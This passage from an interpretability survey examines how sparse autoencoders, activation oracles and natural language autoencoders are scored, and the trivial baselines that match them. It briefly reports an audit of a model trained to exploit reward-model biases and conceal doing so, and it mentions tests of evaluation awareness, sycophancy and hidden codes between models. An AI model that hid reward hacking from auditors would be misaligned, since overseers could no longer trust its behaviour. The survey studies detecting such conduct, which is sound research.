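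They then made some concepts far more common than others, as in real text. The frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000, which puts about 59% of all occurrences in the most common 9% of concepts. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts and TopK recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a typical activation fairly well and still miss most of the concepts, which is a serious problem for someone looking for a rare one.

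Explained variance may still help compare designs. On another artificial test, with correlated concepts and 20 active latents, it ranked the four designs in the same order as recovery did. TopK came first, with an explained variance of 0.90 and an average best cosine of 0.64, and a design called Matryoshka came last, with 0.77 and 0.31.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Real activations come without a list of concepts, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn less:

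- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary vectors are random and never change. Training adjusts the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the dictionary vectors start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and never change. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the dictionary.

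The comparison used four scores, including explained variance, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and reports its accuracy. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing transfers selected latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language people speak in Paris. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

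For the description score, a language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most. A second copy of the model then used only that description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the latent. Half of those texts activated it, so guessing scores 0.5 here too.

In the paper's headline comparison, the constrained autoencoders come close to full training on all four scores, but those scores come from two variants. The scores for reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85 for full training), descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the sparse probing score (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the fully frozen decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents. Its second column shows how much of a dictionary vector of length 1 can point away from the random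 start.

| Variant | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
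| Frozen decoder, directions matched to the data | 0 | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | – | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single partly random variant comes close to full training on every score. The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from directions that Korznikov and colleagues drew to match the covariance of real activations, so those directions contained some information about the model. Picking the best variant for each score also favours the baselines. Across two designs and three layers from two models, with three runs per condition, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With so few runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that partly random autoencoders are as good as fully trained ones.

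The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in a direction learned during training. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any concept, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that almost certainly none of the 73,728 vectors can align exactly with a given concept. Partial alignment may still be enough for a good score.

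Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 hardly changed the scores for probing and editing. But a limit of 0.95 still allows a learned part of 0.31, and freezing the decoder completely lowers explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43 and causal editing from 0.68 to 0.56. The small learned part therefore seems to contribute a great deal to both scores. In sparse probing, however, the fully frozen decoder does slightly better than the soft-frozen ones. The paper's explanation is that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one is likely to correlate with the concept by chance.

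A trivial strategy for causal editing is to change nothing. This fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others, so it should score about 0.5. The fully frozen decoder's score of 0.55 to 0.56 is close to that. At the two other layers tested, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there provide almost no evidence about whether training helps.

Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion is that these scores are not proof that a dictionary's vectors are the network's own concepts, and the experiments do show this. But the claim that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong.

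### Autoencoders for random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the randomised versions kept the trained input embeddings, and others had random ones. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

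In "fuzzing", the method used to score descriptions, a language model reads a latent's description and judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit it. In the largest model, the description scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, random weights gave noticeably lower description scores than trained ones.

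The control suggests why. A random network still gives each word a consistent starting vector, so an autoencoder can find latents that respond to one particular word, and such latents are easy to describe. To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activation. A latent that responds only to "John" scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it stayed lower. This measure did separate trained from random models, but it cannot stand alone, because the noise control had high entropy too. A latent that responds to unrelated words would look abstract by this measure, so researchers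 need to read it together with a description score.

The descriptions of a random network may be accurate, since the network preserves word identity. So a high average score does not show that the descriptions reflect something the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

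If autoencoders isolate useful concepts, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page. They trained probes on selected latents from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five kinds of probe trained directly on the model's activations.

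For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best probe on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. This avoided the unfair advantage autoencoders would have had if many were tested and only the best reported. Autoencoder probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. They also did not help on average when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, they often did worse than ordinary probes. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (an AUROC of 0.99), but its AUROC was only 0.64 after the texts were translated into French.

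Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for autoencoder probes that took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline can produce such a result. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of data sets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes took the highest values over the whole text while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens.

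One latent distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. In that data set, ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts with a space. The latent made this cue easy to spot, but an ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation, so the probe could have led to the same discovery.

These results are strong evidence that sparse autoencoders have no advantage for classifying with labelled examples. They are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders help find concepts that nobody has thought to label, which is a large part of the reason for training them.

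### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

The frozen-component experiments used detection, the task of predicting from a latent's description which texts activate it. Detection does not always produce high scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average of 0.866 for neurons in a model built to have few neurons active at a time, but 0.565 for neurons in an ordinary model, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

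But detection penalizes overly broad descriptions too lightly. Suppose that out of every 10,000 texts, 50 mention an animal, and a latent activates only on the 10 that are about dogs. The test uses 10 texts that activate the latent and 10 random ones that do not. The description "animals" fits all of the first group, and each text in the second has only about a 0.4% chance of mentioning an animal. The description's expected accuracy is therefore 99.8%, although only a fifth of all texts about animals activate the latent. Including texts about other animals, such as cats and horses, in the non-activating group would expose the mistake.

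A description that is too narrow can still score well if the test includes only the texts that activate the latent most. For example, if a latent responds strongly to dogs and weakly to other pets, the description "dogs" gets a perfect score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recomputed its description scores on randomly selected pieces of text to address this concern.

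*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates on the three pets. A description's recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the description, and its precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

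| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a feature activates on pets, the description "animal" has the same recall as "pet" even though it is too broad, and "dog" has the same precision as "pet" even though it is too narrow. Showing people only the strongest activating examples and asking whether a description fits amounts to measuring recall, so it doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad.

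Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any measure. Both start with a neuron and its correct concept, with each input labeled for whether the concept is present. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every version of both tests.

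Only five of 18 measures passed: overlap, F1 (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and silent inputs, detected the extra labels for only 54% of real neurons, mainly because most concepts are rare. If a neuron responds to 10 of 1,000 inputs, 10 wrong extra labels lower balanced accuracy from 1 to 0.995 but halve the overlap. Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of active and silent texts equals balanced accuracy, so the detection scores of 0.87 and 0.90 for the partly frozen and fully trained autoencoders have the same weakness.

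Simulation is more demanding than detection. A language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the latent responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Correlation passed both tests on a random sample of inputs. But researchers often save money by taking half of the sample from the strongest activations, and with that sampling, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how reliably each measure ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 with random sampling and 0.66 with the cheaper sampling.

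### Scores that change with the examples

Even a sound measure is of little use if its scores change from one attempt to the next. Van der Ben and colleagues described and scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They summarised the results by the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

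It is 1 if every latent keeps its score and around 0 if repeated scores agree no better than chance. For a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the results were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but drawing ten different examples from the 100 strongest made a large difference. For one latent, five draws led to almost identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the texts used for scoring must have caused the variation. The latent's detection score was 0.65 every time. Half or more of the variance in simulation scores came from the draw, and less than 7% came from the design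 of the autoencoder. Anyone comparing two designs on a single draw could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

The ICC can also be low because the latents are all about equally easy to describe. This may partly explain the detection result, where scores differed little between latents, but it cannot explain the simulation results, because the average score over all latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws.

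Average detection scores were much steadier, ranging only from 0.611 to 0.629. But Korznikov and colleagues computed their description scores in a single run with 200 latents per autoencoder, and found a gap of only 0.03 between soft-frozen and full training. Their procedure was different, so this gap is only roughly comparable to that range, but it is small enough that they would need several draws to tell whether training the dictionary freely had improved the descriptions.

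## Describing activations in words by repeating the input

Each description in the previous section labels one latent of a sparse autoencoder. A verbalizer describes a whole activation in sentences, which makes it much easier to use, but it can score well by repeating the input or relying on what it learned in training.

### Oracles and autoencoders

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. A researcher gives it activations from a target model and asks, for example, what language the text is in or whether the model suspects a test. The oracle is usually a copy of the target model with further training. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describe the standard recipe, which combines:

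- questions about conversations where an opening instruction reveals the answer, such as an instruction to discuss a paradox from quantum mechanics;
- yes-or-no classification tasks;
- ordinary texts, for which the oracle has to produce the tokens before or after the activation's position.

About 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples are of the last kind, so most of the training rewards recovering nearby text.

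An oracle can only learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic removed that requirement by training a second model to check the first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair a verbalizer, which turns an activation h into a description z, with a reconstructor R, which turns z back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, gives the reason for this design: nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate. Training works as follows:

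1. Cut texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise each text up to that point.
3. Train the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
4. Take new activations and let the verbalizer write several descriptions of each.
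5. Let the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that give a close match, and train the reconstructor to come closer still.

The last two steps repeat many times. Together they minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

and the verbalizer's reward for a single description is −‖h − R(z)‖². A penalty for straying from the style of the summaries keeps the text readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. After the summaries, explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4, and the rest of the training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

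### Why quoting the text pays

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or to contain anything except the input. For the activation at the final "to" in the sentence about Mary and John, the description "the next word will be the person receiving the drink" leaves out the names, the store and the exact wording, all of which may affect the activation, while a word-for-word copy of the sentence includes them all. The reconstructor also starts as a copy of the target model's layers, up to the one that produced the activation, so it can repeat nearly the same computation on the copied sentence. The copied sentence would therefore score almost perfectly as a description, but a reader would learn only what the input was.

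Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion. Their verbalizers sometimes quote sentences from the text. The researchers argue that a description cannot copy the whole text, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. But a description can score well without copying all of it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of each text instead of a description. It reached an explained variance of 0.64 on new texts. An autoencoder whose verbalizer received the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, which removes less than half of the remaining error. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the usual design, which uses one position. Part of its score may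 well come from quoting. Even so, it did about as well as the usual design on most of the practical tests, and better on one.

Reconstruction can also keep improving while the descriptions become less useful. In one of those tests, Qwen had to answer maths problems without writing out any steps, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method. The score rose early in training and then fell, while the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop useful information to make room for details that improve reconstruction more.

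### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

Researchers working with Qwen2.5-7B first trained an autoencoder on summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement about the text false. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then trained the autoencoder in the usual way and compared it with one that had started from normal summaries.

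| Starting summaries | Explained variance after summaries | Explained variance at the end | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims, giving partial credit. It had accepted 21% of the normal autoencoder's claims before the reconstruction training, so the training raised explained variance but made the descriptions less accurate.

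False descriptions can restore an activation if they are wrong in a consistent way. If texts about Latin American textiles tend to come with claims about Portuguese villages, the reconstructor can learn that those claims indicate Latin American textiles. Claude also nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even in its false summaries, which probably helps. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, still reached 0.67.

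Descriptions for larger models are more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer for true claims. When they did this throughout training, it made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague, which is a trivial way to raise a truthfulness score. Using the reward only in a short final phase improved accuracy with much less loss of detail.

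Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one public autoencoder, using its own reconstructor to compare descriptions. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version that differed by one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is compatible with guessing.

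One weakness of the test is that Denamganaï treats the verbalizer's description as true. Verbalizers produce many false claims, so some of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by checking claims against the text and then deleting them one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the damage is a poor guide to which claims in a single description are true.

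### A model that reads only the text

Question-answering tests avoid having to judge descriptions, but many have the flaw that partial-input baselines exposed in language-understanding tests. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* re-examined a popular test in which the target model processes text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer must output a related fact, such as its currency. The test covers six categories of fact, including athletes' sports and the constellations of stars. The paper compared two verbalizers with the same language model given the text and the question but no activations.

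| Method | Input besides the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT, a trained verbalizer | Activations at every position | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, an untrained verbalizer | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Language model alone | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scores are average accuracies. The text-only model had no training for the task and tended to give long answers, which counted as wrong if the fact did not appear in the first 20 tokens. A trained baseline might therefore do better. The averages for Llama were equal, but the trained verbalizer was better at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76), and the text-only model was better at naming the country a food comes from (0.58 against 0.45).

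A verbalizer doesn't receive the text, so it could use this shortcut only if the activations preserve enough of it. To find out, the paper ran an inversion test:

1. Train a separate model to rebuild texts from their activations, using 8.8 million passages.
2. Use it to rebuild the test inputs from activations at layer 15.
3. Give each rebuilt text and its question to an ordinary Llama model, without any activations.

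With activations from every position, this model averaged 0.64 across the six categories, the same as the trained verbalizer. With a single activation, the better of two rebuilding models led to an average of about 0.31, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. But Patchscopes produces one answer for each layer of the verbalizer, and the test counts it as correct if any of those answers is right. With one source layer and a single answer, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10.

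The inversion test shows that the activations contain enough of the text to explain the verbalizers' scores. A good score therefore can't rule out that a verbalizer works by rebuilding the text, though the inversion test doesn't show that the verbalizers do this.

### Text inversion

The same problem affects oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) traces many of their apparent successes to text inversion, which their training on nearby tokens encourages. For example, a Qwen model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 and then wrote "Wait". The researchers gave an oracle only the activations over ". Wait," and asked why the model was reconsidering. The oracle's answer reflected the algebraic identity the model had been using. The researchers then rewrote the earlier reasoning to check the last digit instead, leaving ". Wait," unchanged.

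The oracle's new answer was about checking digits. It could have produced this answer by detecting the model's reason for reconsidering, or just by recovering the phrase "units digit", which came just before the tokens under study. The researchers made 15 such edits, and whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

Training an oracle to reproduce nearby text can stop it from answering the question it is given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles to reproduce up to 50 preceding tokens before training them to answer questions. On one test, the oracles with the most reproduction training produced attempted copies of the text instead of answers.

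*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also reports that oracles scored at or near chance on three tasks where nearby text doesn't help. One task used complete puzzles and versions with a missing fact, such as a swimming pool whose area is given but not its length and width. The researchers collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's reasoning about both the complete and the incomplete puzzles. The oracle gave the same verdict in both cases for 53 of the fragments, and it never identified the missing fact. In another task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, and it kept repeating the same few numbers.

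The third task was to detect sycophancy, where the model changed its answer to agree with the user without mentioning the user in its reasoning. Bauer and colleagues found that accuracy is misleading here because these oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUROC, computed by comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", was 0.83. So the activations helped the oracle distinguish the two cases, though some of the signal may come from the wording of the reasoning, which a text-only classifier could also use.

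Bauer and colleagues wrote new training questions about what the model would write next, choosing ones that are hard to answer from the text so far. They also built a test that uses activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. Their oracles improved substantially on this test. It rules out answers that depend only on the visible tokens, but an activation also carries information about earlier text, and an oracle could pass by recovering that information.

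A stricter control is a copy of the oracle that trains on the same questions but receives the full text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues ran this control early in their project, and it performed about as well as the oracle, but they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. They also trained oracles on narrow classification tasks, and these oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

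### Answers from the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer that recovers the input by text inversion may fill in the rest of its answer from its own knowledge. If the input mentions the United States, any capable model can add that the currency is the dollar, whether or not the target model knows this. To separate the two models' knowledge, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* taught target models facts that the verbalizers did not learn, such as the home countries and favourite foods of imaginary people. The table shows how often each method named the right country when used with Llama models.

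| Facts taught to the target model | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented people and invented facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, LIT scores twice as high as the text-only model, but almost all of LIT's score disappears when the countries can no longer be guessed from the names. The higher score is therefore not good evidence that LIT uses the activations. When given activations from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers gave answers that matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones.

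The paper then reversed the experiment by teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer and not to the target. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, although the target had not been trained on any facts about these people. The paper takes this as evidence that the verbalizer's answers come from its own training. Part of the score could be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts. A comparison with random guessing would have helped.

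A case study in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* had a similar result without any new facts. Chinese models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and the researchers hoped that an oracle could reveal the information Qwen3 censored. The oracle did produce censored information, but it did so more readily when given no activations. Training the oracle had apparently weakened its own censorship.

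### Evidence of more than the input

Explained variance fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their verbalizers' descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Denamganaï found that rewriting a description caused a loss of only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. These tests are good evidence that the verbalizer and reconstructor have not developed a private code hidden in the choice of words. They are weaker evidence against copying the input, because a paraphrased quotation still conveys the text.

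Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the request, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. A verbalizer that only repeated the text could not produce this advantage.

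Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone, so the information was still in the text. The verbalizer was also trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have picked up some of that model's skill at describing writers. Training a copy of Qwen on the same summaries, with the text as input, would test this explanation.

Secret words provide cleaner evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. It gave the three versions of each original model the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion cannot explain the difference, because the text was identical.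 The verbalizers' own knowledge cannot explain it either, because they came from the original models and were not trained on the secrets.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an audit in which an AI agent had to find out why a model misbehaved. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented research about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents without access to the training data could identify the cause using a natural language autoencoder, but not reliably using a sparse autoencoder.

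The autoencoder's descriptions included reward-model biases even for ordinary prompts such as a request for an omelette recipe, so the input cannot be the source. But the biases could have come from the verbalizer's own weights, since it started as a copy of the misbehaving model and already contained the invented research. This matters for the stronger claim that the description reveals what the model was representing at that moment, but not much for the audit, because the agent needed to know what the model had learned.

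Interventions support the stronger claim in some cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house". The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but object that it could represent the instructions rather than a belief.

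The autoencoder's results on evaluation awareness are harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description indicated a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model itself never mentioned a test. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it. But rewriting also changes the format, which was enough to mislead the probes in Devbunova's experiments. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that encoded only benchmark formatting would respond the same way.

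### Predicting behaviour from the transcript

Fine-tuning a model to keep one secret gives a verbalizer an unusually clear target. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests whether the same tools help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explains code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and says that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The true range is 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names had apparently misled it.

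A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers had already run every edit, so they knew each edit's actual effect. The baseline predictor saw only the transcript. Other predictors could also make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

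None of the tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The results were similar for a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools' output did influence the predictions, but it misled the predictor about as often as it helped. It usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases where the edit mattered.

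By contrast, all three kinds of tool have helped in audits of narrowly fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the simple strategy of looking for a concept in the tool's output that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word, often works in those audits. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the conversation, such as a parameter name, so a predictor that reads the transcript already has it.

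The experiment covers only causes that researchers can test by editing a prompt. The results might differ for a cause such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, but nobody has verified answers for such cases. The predictors also were not allowed to intervene on the model's activations, because that would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can then check. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others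 from the same research to two older Claude models, without giving the causes. For every behaviour, a model's first three guesses included the cause found with the autoencoder at least 60% of the time. In the Russian case, Claude Opus 4.1's guesses included it in all ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.5's in six. However, someone must notice a behaviour before a model can guess its cause, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may be valuable for scanning large numbers of transcripts for anything unusual.

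## Baselines that interpretability claims should beat

The table puts the main cases so far side by side.

| Score | Trivial strategy | What it exploits | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on inference tests | Read only the hypothesis | Data: crowd workers' word choices | A model trained on hypotheses alone (Gururangan and colleagues) |
| Probe accuracy on parts of speech | Memorise each word's usual tag | Capacity of the probe | One random tag per word (Hewitt and Liang) |
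| AUROC for evaluation awareness | Detect benchmark layout | Data: layout predicts the label | Users' messages rewritten as test questions (Devbunova) |
| Comprehensiveness of highlights | Delete any words at all | Reference point: confidence on damaged text | Random highlights of the same length (Zhou and Shah) |
| Accuracy from highlighted pixels alone | Signal the label through the choice of pixels | Capacity of the selector | An evaluator trained on randomly hidden inputs (Jethani and colleagues) |
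| Recovery under patching | Copy the last-layer activation | Reference point: the clean run already holds the answer | Donor prompts that share the answer or the reasoning, but not both |
| Circuit faithfulness | Keep nearly the whole network | Reference point: no charge for size | Random circuits of a stated size (Shi and colleagues) |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Let the map do the task | Capacity of the map | The same map on a random network, and on new names (Sutter and colleagues) |
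| Explained variance | Store one average vector per token | Data: the current token accounts for much of the variation | A token lookup table, as in the work of Dooms and Wilhelm |
| Description scores for latents | Find latents that respond to one word | Data: words are easy to describe | Autoencoders for random transformers (Heap and colleagues) |
| Accuracy of a verbalizer's answers | Recover the text and fill in the rest | Data, and capacity of the verbalizer | A language model that gets only the text (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*) |

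The third column matters most in practice because it determines the remedy. If the data contain a shortcut, researchers need new examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because a smaller tool or a better formula will not remove it. A tool with too much capacity can reach a high score even on clean data, so the remedy is to run it where there is nothing to find, for example on random tags or random weights. A badly chosen reference point is the easiest problem to fix, because it is often enough to compare the same results with something better than zeros or an untouched input.

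With verbalizers, two of these problems occur at once. The data contains a shortcut and the verbalizer has knowledge of its own, so neither removing the shortcut nor restricting the verbalizer is enough alone.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that one kind of statistical test would suit nearly all of these methods. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. Some places matched by chance because the analysis tested a great many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

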